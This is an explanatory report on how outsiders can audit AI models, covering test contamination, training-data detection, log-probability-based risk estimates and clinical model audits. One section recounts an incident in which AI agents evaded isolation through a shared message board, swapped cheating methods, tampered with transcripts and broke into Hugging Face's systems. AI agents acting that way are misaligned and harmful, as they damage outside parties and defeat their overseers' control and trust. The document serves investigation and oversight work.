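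How much the hospital can correct the score depends on what the developer discloses. If the developer lists the 200 seen questions and the model's answers, anyone can drop them and recalculate. If it discloses only that the model saw 20% of the questions, the model must have got at least 470 of the other 800 right, even if it answered every seen question correctly. As long as having seen a question did not make the model worse at it, its accuracy on unseen questions is between 59% and 67%. With no disclosure, the hospital cannot tell whether the score needs correcting. Even the full list does not show exactly how much of the 35-point gap comes from having seen the questions, because well-known questions spread further on the web and may also be easier.

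Larger models do not seem to be safer from contamination. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a machine translation experiment in which contamination severely inflated the results and affected larger models more.

Contamination also goes beyond exact copies. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) distinguishes test questions that appear word for word in the training data from those that are paraphrased or have an added introduction, and notes that versions in other languages are even harder to detect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for the usual search: a test question is suspicious if eight-word sequences from the training data cover more than 80% of it. This check would miss a Polish translation of an English question.

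### How well can outsiders detect training data?

Without the data, an assessor has to look for traces of it in the model, and some checks need only queries. A test's creator can hide a unique string, called a *canary*, in the published file and later check whether a model can reproduce it. A tester can reword the questions and look for a large drop in accuracy, or compare accuracy on questions published before and after the developer stopped collecting data. These checks can raise suspicion that a model was trained on the test, but they can rarely rule it out. The developer may have removed the canary and kept the questions, and accuracy may be lower on newer questions only because they are harder.

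The statistical methods use log-probabilities, because training on a text usually raises the probability the model gives it. *Membership inference* means using such signals to judge whether a particular text was in the training data. The hard part is choosing what to compare the text with, since a model also gives high probability to predictable text it has never seen.

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three methods that judge whether a model was trained on a set of questions, taking the set as a whole. LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect questions with similar ones that the model is known not to have seen. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference trains a small model to write the comparison text. CoDeC measures how well the model predicts a question after being shown another from the same test. Such an example normally makes unfamiliar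 text easier to predict, so if it often makes prediction worse, the model may have memorised the material.

Across 25 models and 335 checks, the methods reached the correct verdict 201 times, or 60%. The other verdicts were wrong or inconclusive. Even 60% may overstate how well the methods work. In 18 checks on versions of OLMo 2, LLM Dataset Inference was right 12 times. Always answering "not in the training data" would have been right 15 times, because only three of the checks involved questions that the models had trained on. The method's six errors were all false alarms, on two tests that the models had not trained on. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that it had picked up differences in difficulty or style between the suspect questions and the comparison questions.

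The medical results are more relevant to the hospital. MedQA-USMLE is a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. LLM Dataset Inference failed to detect training on these questions in any of the seven medical models. It correctly reported that the questions held back for testing had not been used in training, but it gave the same answer for the questions the models had seen, so a hospital could not have used it to tell the two apart.

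Banaei and colleagues' experiment helps explain why detection is so difficult. They repeated the final training stage of the smallest OLMo 2 model, covering 50 billion tokens, with the same data in the same order, except that they swapped in 7,814 documents. The Allen Institute's own model, trained without those documents, served as the comparison. Each document had a partner of similar type, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which of the two went in. Earlier experiments had often compared older documents with newer ones, which a program could tell apart by topic or style without using the model.

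Training on a document once made each of its tokens about 2% more probable on average. But scientific papers left out of the training data also became about 4% more probable, because the model had trained on similar papers. An outsider who saw only that a paper had become more probable could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the model had trained on it.

Comparing the model with its twin gave a discrimination score of 0.767, on the same scale as the sepsis scores, where 0.5 is chance. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of documents outside the training data, the comparison identified only 3.8% of those in it. If a thousand patients asked whether their records were in the training data, and half were, this test would find 19 of the 500, miss 481 and wrongly flag five other patients. A better statistic, with separate thresholds for each type of document, raised the share identified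 to 31.4%. However, no outsider has an exact twin of the model, and methods without a comparison model did little better than chance.

Groups of documents were much easier to detect. With the twin, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. The same test needed 87 pairs with only the published version of the model from before the final stage. Repetition also helped, and the method caught most papers that had appeared between four and eight times, at a 1% false-alarm rate. A popular test copied across the web may therefore be easier to detect than one patient's letter. These figures come from one small model, and larger ones may behave differently.

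Thirteen pairs were enough for Banaei and colleagues, while Zarzecki and colleagues' methods failed with a thousand questions or more. Banaei and colleagues succeeded because they had properly matched documents and a nearly identical model to compare with. These were available only because the Allen Institute had published its data, training recipe and intermediate models. Detection from outside thus works best when the developer has already disclosed enough for an auditor to search the data directly. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical detection cannot yet replace openness about where the data came from.

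The hospital can avoid most of this difficulty by testing on its own archive, because messages that have never left its systems are very unlikely to be in anyone's training data. This works only as long as the hospital's contracts stop the companies that receive the messages from training on them.

### Tracing a behaviour back to training

Training data can also help explain why a model did something harmful. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Later that month METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, proposed that independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, the investigation of serious incidents like this one. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the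 models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and run classifiers over the training data. For the most thorough investigations, it also recommends *ablations*, in which the developer repeats training with parts of the data removed.

METR investigated the incident with help from a researcher at Redwood Research, but its agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had used an improvised message board to share ways of cheating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible to solve as instructed. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using such boards during training since May. A researcher said that OpenAI had also trained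 agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed each other's requests.

There are at least two possible explanations. Training may have rewarded agents for cheating on tasks they could not solve, or agents that had learned to cooperate legitimately may have kept doing so in a setting where they shouldn't have. A summary that mentioned "cybersecurity tasks and collaborative tasks" would fit both. A classifier, such as a language model instructed to label each training record, could count how often agents had used an unauthorised board and how often those attempts had earned a reward. Thousands of rewarded cases would make the first explanation much more plausible.

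A count still would not prove the cause. To test that, the developer could train one copy of the model with the suspect records and one without, then give both the same impossible tasks. If only the first copy cheated, the records probably mattered. If both did, the records were not necessary, since other data could have taught the same habit, but they might still have been sufficient. Training runs also differ by chance, so the developer would need several runs or a closely matched pair.

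Repeating all of a large model's training would be very expensive, but some questions can be answered by repeating only part of it. Banaei and colleagues' experiment, in effect an ablation, repeated a stage that accounted for little more than 1% of the model's training tokens. This works only if the behaviour under investigation arose in the repeated stage.

The classifiers also make mistakes. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR used one to look for transcripts that agents had tampered with. It flagged 96 cases but missed several others, including one by the agent that had started the message board. Investigators would have to check a sample of the training records by hand before relying on a classifier's count.

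### Developers' objections, and searches on request

Developers have commercial, privacy and legal reasons for keeping training data private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes training information as commercially sensitive and explains that the company gives selected evaluators deep access instead of publishing everything. Other readers then have to trust the evaluators' conclusions without seeing all the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

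The objection is reasonable for the exact mix of data and the tasks a developer designs to train its agents, because competitors could copy them. It is much weaker for facts that would hardly help a competitor, such as whether a particular medical test appears in the data.

Privacy is a stronger reason not to hand over copies. Training data can include health and financial records, and each additional copy could leak. Developers also face legal risk. Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic settled one copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. A detailed list of sources could help other authors sue. That explains why a developer might not disclose its sources, but it gives a buyer no reason to assume that the developer used the data lawfully.

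A developer can meet many of these concerns by keeping the data and running searches for an auditor. The auditor sends test questions, phrases or instructions for a classifier, and receives counts or a few matching passages. Developers already search their own records on a very large scale. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, including some from training environments, for *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), looking for signs that its models had reached the internet. A simple first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which its model Claude then reviewed.

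The same case shows why an auditor should not simply accept the result. Anthropic's earlier search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three incidents in which its models broke into real systems. The company discovered only later, while preparing files for METR, that it had missed some relevant transcripts, and those contained a fourth incident.

METR had a way to check the searches OpenAI ran for it. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts selected by keyword. After METR pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI ran a broader search and shared 1,196. METR then took 100 random messages from a separate copy of the message board and looked for the agents that had written them. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts had gaps and recorded only a little over 90% of it. The transcripts were records of test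 runs, not training data, but an auditor could check a search of training data in a similar way. It could mix its real questions with passages that are almost certainly in the data, such as old encyclopaedia articles, and passages it has just written. If the search misses the first group or reports matches for the second, the auditor knows that something is wrong. This check catches a faulty search more reliably than a dishonest one, since a dishonest developer could recognise the old articles and answer correctly for those.

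Searches on request also carry risks. An auditor who can ask whether a particular patient's letter is in the data can learn something private about that patient, so the developer may have to limit such questions or return only totals. Searching for test questions also reveals them to the developer, so the auditor needs an agreement that the developer will not train on them.

Even if the search finds nothing, the auditor has to record how they searched. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that a contamination audit state what counted as contamination, what access the auditor had, how they calibrated the detector, how often it raises false alarms, and how much time passed between the test's publication and the end of data collection. The auditor should also record the date of the search, because later training data may include a test that this year's did not.

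## What can be learned from queries, and what do log-probabilities add?

A hospital that never sees the training data can still test the model on its own messages. How much the test proves depends on how many messages the hospital sends, how it chose them, and whether the interface returns only the label or also the probability the model assigned to it.

### What a clean test establishes

Suppose the hospital draws *n* messages at random from its archive and the tool gets every one right. The calculation that gave 149 messages for the 2% claim also works in reverse. The upper bound on the failure rate *p*, at 95% confidence, is the rate at which the chance of *n* correct answers in a row drops to 5%:

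(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last line uses the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*. With 3,000 clean messages the bound is 1 failure in 1,000, so a tool that passed could still fail about 1,000 times in a million messages. If the tool makes one error in the 3,000, the bound rises to about 1 in 630.

The bound is weaker for a rare hazard because few of the test messages contain one. Basu and colleagues found a hazard in about 8% of real messages, so 3,000 messages would include roughly 250 hazards. Even if the tool catches all of them, it could still miss up to 3/250, or 1.2%, of all hazards. The bound tightens only in proportion to the number of messages. To support a claim of one failure in a million, the hospital would need three million reliably labeled messages, far more than the 2,000 that three physicians labeled in Basu and colleagues'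 study.

The bound holds only if the test messages are a random draw from the messages the tool will meet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a small test can miss failures either because real use involves far more queries or because the real queries are of a different kind. A larger test helps with the number of queries but not with a difference in kind. Suppose the hospital lets patients dictate messages after the test is over, and dictated messages, full of transcription errors, make up 1% of the traffic. The archive contained none, so the tool could fail on all of them without contradicting the test. The overall failure rate could then be as high as

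0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 1.1%

That is about 11,000 failures in a million messages, compared with an upper bound of 1,000. Another 3,000 messages from the old archive would hardly change the figure.

Messages also provide less evidence when they come in related groups. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of a mathematics test whose 2,500 questions are 250 questions translated into several languages. Accounting for this grouping made the standard error, a measure of how far a score is likely to be off by chance, 1.88 times as large. The 2,500 questions therefore carried about as much information as 700 unrelated ones. If the hospital's 3,000 messages came from 300 patients, and the tool interpreted either all of a patient's messages correctly or none of them, the test would amount to 300 observations and the bound would be 1%.

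### Reading a probability instead of waiting for an answer

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can label the same message correctly 99,999 times and wrongly once. An auditor has to sample the same prompt about 300,000 times (3/0.00001) to have a 95% chance of seeing an answer with probability 1 in 100,000. Measuring how often that answer occurs takes around a million samples, according to Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. A million samples would contain about ten such answers, and a count of ten is typically off by about a third through chance.

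With log-probabilities, the auditor can pick the bad answer in advance and ask how likely the model was to write it. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt *c* and the tokens before it:

*P*(*x* | *c*) = ∏ₜ *p*(*xₜ* | *c*, *x*₁, …, *xₜ*₋₁)

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. If the answer is a single-token label, one log-probability of −11.5 shows that the model gives it with a probability of about 1 in 100,000. Estimating that probability by sampling would take hundreds of thousands of samples. To get the log-probability, the auditor needs an interface that scores supplied text, or at least one that lists the bad label the auditor is looking for among the alternatives to the label the model chose.

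Many models that look safe seem to give bad answers on rare occasions. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, without tricks to get round refusals. They first took one answer per request, always choosing the most probable token, and then sampled 10,000 answers to each. They used another model to judge which answers were harmful.

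| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the rise could come from the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one false flag after 10,000 samples. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, which implies at most about two false flags per 100,000 of that model's answers. Unless the judge was much less reliable on the other models' answers, false flags cannot explain most of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

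Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A precise probability for one prompt is therefore a poor estimate of the probability for the same request worded differently.

### What probabilities do to the margin of error

Log-probabilities also help with failures that are not rare. Let *pᵢ* be the chance that the tool mislabels message *i*. An auditor who takes one answer per message records a 1 for a failure and a 0 otherwise, and the variance of that record has two parts:

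Var(record) = Var(*pᵢ*) + E[*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)]

Var(*pᵢ*) arises because some messages are harder than others, and E[*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)] because the model can answer the same message differently. Miller uses this split, a standard result in statistics, to show what an evaluator gains by reading probabilities.

Suppose the average failure rate is 0.1 and the variance between messages is 0.01. A record of ones and zeros with mean 0.1 has a total variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so sampling the answers accounts for 0.08 of it. If the auditor instead records *pᵢ*, read from the log-probabilities, this sampling variance disappears and the variance per message falls to 0.01. The remaining variance comes from differences between the messages, and the auditor can reduce its effect only by testing more of them.

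The saving matters because a physician must label every message. To estimate the failure rate to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence, the hospital needs 864 messages if it uses sampled answers and 96 if it uses probabilities. Each figure is (1.96/0.02)² times the variance per message.

| What the auditor wants | With sampled answers | With the probability of the bad output |
|---|---|---|
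| To see an answer that one prompt produces once in 100,000 tries | About 300,000 answers | One reading |
| To estimate the failure rate above to within 2 percentage points | 864 messages | 96 messages |
| To see a failure that occurs every time, but only on one message in 100,000 | About 300,000 messages | About 300,000 messages |

The last row is the important exception. When a problem is rare because few messages trigger it, the probabilities for ordinary messages may show no sign of it, and the auditor has to find one of the triggering messages first.

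The hospital can get much of the saving in the middle row without log-probabilities by asking the model to label each message several times. With *K* answers per message, the variance is 0.01 + 0.08/*K*. Eight answers bring it to 0.02, so the physicians label 192 messages and the model gives 1,536 answers, each usually much cheaper than a physician's label.

Miller advises against removing the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, because this changes the model under test. For example, a tool might have a 10% chance of mislabeling each message at its normal temperature. At temperature zero it would always choose the more probable label, which is the right one, so the test would find no failures. Patients would still get the wrong label one time in ten if the product ran at its normal temperature.

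*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on various tests, with both models in a pair answering the same questions, and found that the variance from sampling answers was usually larger than the variance from the choice of questions. One of the tests, HumanEval, has 164 programming problems. Two models tested on separate sets of that size would have to differ by about 11 percentage points for the gap to be statistically significant. If both models answered the same questions and their results were averaged over repeated tries, a gap of 2 to 4 points would be enough. Testing this way would most help the software company that builds the hospital's product, since it mainly needs to know which of several models is better. Wang's results come from tests such as mathematics and coding, and the relative size of the two sources of variance could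 be different for patients' messages.

### Failures that depend on rare messages

Jones and colleagues found a partial way round the exception in the last row of the table. Their idea is that a test with no failures may still contain near misses, meaning queries for which the bad answer was much more probable than usual, though still unlikely. They measured this probability for each query and looked at the highest values. As the number of queries grew, the highest value rose in a regular way. In symbols, if *p* is the probability that a query produces the bad answer, they define a score

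*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*)

and find that, for the riskiest queries, the highest score to expect in *n* queries rises roughly in a straight line with ln *n*. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in real use.

Tests of this forecasting method covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models, using automatically written requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. Forecasts of the risk in 90,000 queries, made from 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. About a third of the forecasts for the single riskiest query were too low. For a safety decision, underestimating the risk is worse than overestimating it, so an auditor should not treat a forecast as a bound in the way that 3/*n* is.

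The method also needs test queries that resemble real ones, including some that come close to triggering the behaviour being assessed. A secret phrase that switches the model's behaviour would probably leave the probabilities for all other messages unchanged, so there would be no trend to extrapolate.

Access to a model's internals allows other ways to estimate how often it would produce a rare output. Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) describes methods that search for inputs that trigger the output. It also describes methods that fit a mathematical distribution to the model's activations and calculate how often an activation drawn from it would produce the output, without finding such an input. Parulekar and Liu's *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) develops this second approach for outputs triggered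 by between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. In this range, the searches often found nothing and returned an estimate of zero. The activation-based methods avoided that, but the best-known one tended to overestimate the rarest probabilities, and the new one depends on how well the fitted distribution matches the real activations. Parulekar and Liu tested very small models, with one, two and four layers, so it is too early to expect such an estimate for a commercial model.

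### Where one reading is not enough

Many interfaces return log-probabilities only for the few most probable tokens. Suppose an interface lists five, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01, 0.005, 0.002 and 0.001. The unlisted tokens have a combined probability of 0.002, and none of them can be above 0.001. If "routine" is one of them, the hospital can't tell from this list whether the model would output it once in 2,000 times or once in 100,000.

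Longer answers raise a different difficulty, because the same bad advice can be worded in many ways. If a model could tell a patient to ignore chest pain in 1,000 different wordings, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, the patient would get that advice one time in 100. An auditor who scored only one of those wordings would underestimate the risk by a factor of 1,000. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues scored one fixed sentence or one telling keyword, which takes a single pass through the model. They acknowledge that the probability of a fixed sentence may not reflect how likely the model is to give useful instructions. Judging sampled answers comes closer to measuring that likelihood but takes far more computation. The hospital's tool is easier to assess because the software company can restrict it to a few labels and add up the probabilities of any variants, such as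 "Urgent" and "urgent".

The most serious limit concerns models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The probability of a label then depends on every reasoning trace *r* the model might have written:

*P*(label) = Σᵣ *P*(*r*) *P*(label | *r*)

Suppose 90% of traces conclude that a message is urgent and 10% that it is routine, and that the model almost always writes the label its trace has led up to. An auditor who reads the log-probability after one trace will see a value close to certainty, usually for "urgent", because it describes only the last step. It gives no information about the other 10%. To find those cases, the auditor has to sample whole traces. For a failure with probability 1 in 100,000, that again means about 300,000 answers, each now longer because it includes a trace. Miller therefore recommends reading probabilities only for tests without a chain of thought,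 and sampling repeated answers for the rest.

Some methods sample more cleverly. Angell and colleagues altered each model so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled from the altered model, and then corrected for the alteration. If *q*(*x*) is the probability of an answer under the altered model, *p*(*x*) its probability under the original, and *h*(*x*) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *k* answers is

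(1/*k*) Σᵢ *h*(*xᵢ*) *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*)

A harmful answer that the altered model writes 1,000 times as often as the original is given a weight of 1/1,000. The weighted estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

They made the altered models by changing activations, which requires access to the internals. They mention prompting as another way to make a model less safe, and an outsider could try that, for instance by giving the model standing instructions to be reckless. The outsider would still need *p*(*x*), the probability that the model would have written the same answer under its normal instructions, so the method can't be used through an interface that returns no log-probabilities.

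Liu and colleagues' method needs no such correction. It starts many answers at once, pauses them at intervals, and groups the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in the failure. It then makes extra copies of the answers that seem more likely to do so, keeps fewer of the common harmless ones, and weights each copy so that the total probability in every group stays the same. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the auditor forms the groups, though poor groups make the method slower. They form the groups using the model's internal representations, but they also examine a score for the unfinished text, which an outsider could compute if the interface allowed them to continue a partial answer. For this task, access to the internals would therefore mainly save computing time.

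### Blinded tests on clinical models

Two experiments from November 2026 suggest that an auditor can learn a great deal from queries that return numbers. Both involve models that predict a patient's risk from a short list of facts, a kind of predictive AI that many hospitals already use.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial. The models used 25 facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness. Some predicted death within six months, and the others predicted death or dependency at six months. They then made 24 copies of the models and planted one flaw in each. Eight copies underestimated risk for a particular subgroup, eight reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and eight had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or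 delay before treatment.

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model in that family. It could send made-up patient records to a model and run calculations on its predictions, but could not see the model's internals or any real patient's record. It audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which were flawed. The median audit took 16 minutes.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). The three runs on each model always agreed, so the sample is closer to 24 independent cases than to 72, and the 95% interval is 80% to 99%. The flaw it missed was the weakest of the reversals. A simple program written by Liu and Yang found all 24 flaws, but they wrote it knowing what kinds of flaw to look for. GPT-6 Astra's instructions also named the three kinds, so the experiment does not show how well it would find an unexpected kind of flaw.

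It also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 655 (60%) failed a test that Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of the failed reports still described something real. In 412 cases the model behaved as reported but the effect was below the threshold, and another 79 reports were true for at least 5% of patients. The remaining 164, or 15% of all checkable reports, matched nothing in the model.

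The order of such a list helps a hospital only if it already knows that the model has a serious flaw. The first item was the planted flaw in 68 of the 69 successful runs. But 21 of the 24 runs on clean models also listed at least one problem, and the first item passed the check in only six of those 21. Otherwise, the hospital needs to check each item separately, which a program can do with further queries.

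In a few extra runs on the two clean neural networks, GPT-6 Astra could also use the weights. Liu and Yang scored how well its written description reproduced a network's predictions, with 1 being a perfect match. The description scored 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them.

Liu and Yang's companion study, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), tested this more thoroughly on simulated patients and networks of up to 38,401 weights. With a calculation tool, GPT-6 Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs that had one, and it did as well from predictions alone as with the weights. One network had learned from records that left out some deaths among older women farmers, who made up about 4% of the patients. GPT-6 Astra identified this group in all three runs with the weights and in all three without. With the weights but no calculation tool, it became unreliable on a network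 of only 3,457 weights.

The results depend on the tool returning each patient's exact *log-odds*, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the predicted risk. The planted subgroup flaws lowered the log-odds by 1, which turns a predicted risk of 30% into 14%. With exact numbers, the auditor can see this by comparing two made-up patients. If a language model wrote only "urgent" or "routine", with those same probabilities, it would have to label each patient about 100 times to give the auditor an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a shift of 0.15, the median size of the small jumps in GPT-6 Astra's reports, it would have to label each patient over 3,000 times. A risk score that returned only "high" or "low" would give the same answer every time for the same patient, so the auditor would have to change the patient's age or blood pressure in small steps until the answer changed.

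The planted subgroups were also large, at 6% to 13% of patients, so 3,000 ordinary records would include at least 180 people from each. GPT-6 Astra did find one reversal that affected only about 1% of patients, but that flaw changed their log-odds by almost 4 on average. Neither study tested a flaw triggered by a rare combination of inputs. An auditor can also explore 25 facts about a patient one at a time and in pairs, but can't test every sentence a patient might write. The finding that weights add little therefore applies to small risk models and may not hold for the language model that sorts the hospital's messages.

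A description of a model can be faithful even when the model is wrong. GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 relationships in the clean models that a physician would not expect. Only 11% held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of facts. A hospital needs patients' records as well as queries to find out whether a model's odd behaviour reflects something real about patients.

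### Why developers withhold probabilities

If probabilities are so useful to auditors, developers need a reason to hold them back. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and co-authors, and separately Matthew Finlayson and co-authors, showed that a model's output probabilities leak facts about the model itself. The reason lies in its last step. A language model condenses everything it has read into a list of *d* numbers, *h*, and multiplies it by a fixed table of weights, *W*, to get a logit for every token:

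*z* = *Wh*

A model may have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, but it computes their logits by multiplying a matrix *W* by a hidden vector *h* that contains only a few thousand numbers. If *h* contains *d* numbers, the lists of logits can vary in only *d* independent ways, however many prompts an outsider tries. Someone who collects enough of these lists can work out *d*, which indicates the model's size, and learn something about *W*. Probabilities also help a competitor train an imitation, because they carry more information per answer than the text alone.

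This is a better argument against giving everyone the full list of probabilities than against giving a hospital the few it needs. If a service returns only the probabilities of three permitted labels, an outsider gets three numbers per message, and these can vary in at most three independent ways whatever the size of the model. A developer could offer this restricted service, or give vetted auditors more under contract, without exposing the whole last layer to the public.

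In late 2026 the largest providers offer less access to log-probabilities than they used to. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove requests for them unless the model's reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. The guide does not explain the restriction. Even with reasoning off, log-probability requests have not always worked on OpenAI's models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's forum, customers tested several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. They could get the log-probability of the chosen token, but requests for two or more alternatives often failed with an error.

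Google introduced log-probabilities for its Gemini models on its Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented them as a way to see why a model chose one word over another. Customers later reported that the feature had stopped working overnight (*Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*). J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a fault (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*) and was told that it was intended and that the 3.x models no longer return log-probabilities, though the answer did not cover Gemini 4.

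Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a service that lets customers use Claude models with software written for OpenAI's models. The service ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that part of the reply empty. The documentation for Pydantic, a third-party software library, lists settings for requesting them from xAI, which makes the Grok models. These settings do not guarantee that a given model will return log-probabilities.

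Anyone who runs an openly available model on their own machines can read every logit. With a hosted model, the hospital can lose access to log-probabilities without warning, as Google's customers did, and would then lose a useful way to notice that the model has changed. Before it designs a test around log-probabilities, the hospital should get the provider to commit in the contract to supplying them. It should also check that the finished product can use the model with the same settings as the test. If the hospital turns reasoning off to get log-probabilities, but the finished product reasons before it labels a message, the test results will come from a different setup than the one patients encounter.

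## How much does access matter when the property to measure is known?

An auditor often knows what to measure. A regulator may limit how much more often a tool flags messages from men as urgent than messages from women, or a hospital may want to know whether the answers a supplier reports came from the model. Goyal and colleagues asked whether such measurements improve most with deeper access to the model, more queries, or more computing power to analyse the results. They ran the same audits many times with different amounts of each.

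### How one resource can replace another

The experiment covers three tasks: estimating the gap between two groups, detecting answers that a developer has falsified, and detecting lies told by a language model. For each task, Goyal and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small neural network that receives whatever the auditor can see and returns an estimate or a verdict.

At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final output. The next level added the logit or a summary of the log-probabilities. Further levels added activations from the model's hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with the layer nearest the output. The measure of data was the number of queries or, for lies, the number of example replies. The measure of computing power was the probe's size, which ranged from about 500 to 200,000 weights.

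They trained the probe 64 times at every combination, with fresh draws of the data and different random starting points. This gives a score *P*(*a*, *n*, *c*) for each amount of access *a*, data *n* and computing power *c*. A *level curve* joins combinations with the same score, as a contour line on a map joins places of the same height. If a curve runs from high access and few queries to low access and many queries, the auditor can trade one for the other at the rate the curve shows. If it runs parallel to a resource's axis, more of that resource does not improve the audit.

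Each score is a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve, because a better method might learn more from the same information. The probe also needs training examples with known answers. To estimate the gap between groups, it learned from 1,155 other classifiers whose gaps the researchers had measured, and nobody auditing one hospital product has such a collection. The level curves are therefore more useful for deciding what access auditors should get than for running an audit.

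The experiment did not include documents or training data, so it cannot show whether a page about how the developer trained the model would have been more useful than access to a hidden layer. The probe also could not choose its next query based on earlier answers. GPT-6 Astra could do this in Liu and Yang's tests of clinical models, and it did as well without the weights as with them.

### Gaps between groups

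The gap in the first task is the difference between a model's average prediction for two groups:

Δ = |E[*f*(*x*) | group 1] − E[*f*(*x*) | group 0]|

If a tool flags 30% of men's messages and 22% of women's, the gap, Δ, is 0.08. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data. Each classifier took five inputs, one of which marked the group. They pushed some classifiers towards a wide gap and others towards a narrow one. The probe then estimated each gap using 4 to 100 queries.

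More access cut the average error of the estimate by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 weights, and larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain what the auditor needs. The benefit of larger probes is partly an artefact, because 100 queries made the input so long that the smallest probes could have only one or two neurons per layer.

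An auditor who only has to decide whether a gap exceeds a legal limit can stop as soon as the evidence is clear. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, tested this approach with a limit of 0.05 and at most 4,000 queries. After each query, the auditor computes

Λ = ln(*L*₁ / *L*₀)

*L*₁ is the probability of the answers so far under the best-fitting gap above 0.05, and *L*₀ is their probability under the best-fitting gap of 0.05 or less. The auditor declares a violation when Λ reaches 2.77, which means the answers are 16 times as probable under the best-fitting forbidden gap as under the best-fitting permitted one. The auditor declares compliance if Λ falls to −1.56. If the queries run out before Λ reaches either threshold, the audit ends without a verdict.

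The models used two US census datasets to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, and the audits compared men with women. One test covered everyone, and the other covered only people who did earn more than $50,000, to check whether the model identified high earners equally well among men and women. The table gives the average number of queries over 20 runs for the better-trained model on each dataset.

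| Data and people compared | True gap | Decisions only | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, everyone | 0.092 | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| Adult dataset, everyone | 0.172 | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| California, high earners | 0.020 | 2,711 | 1,060 | 3,329, mostly no verdict |
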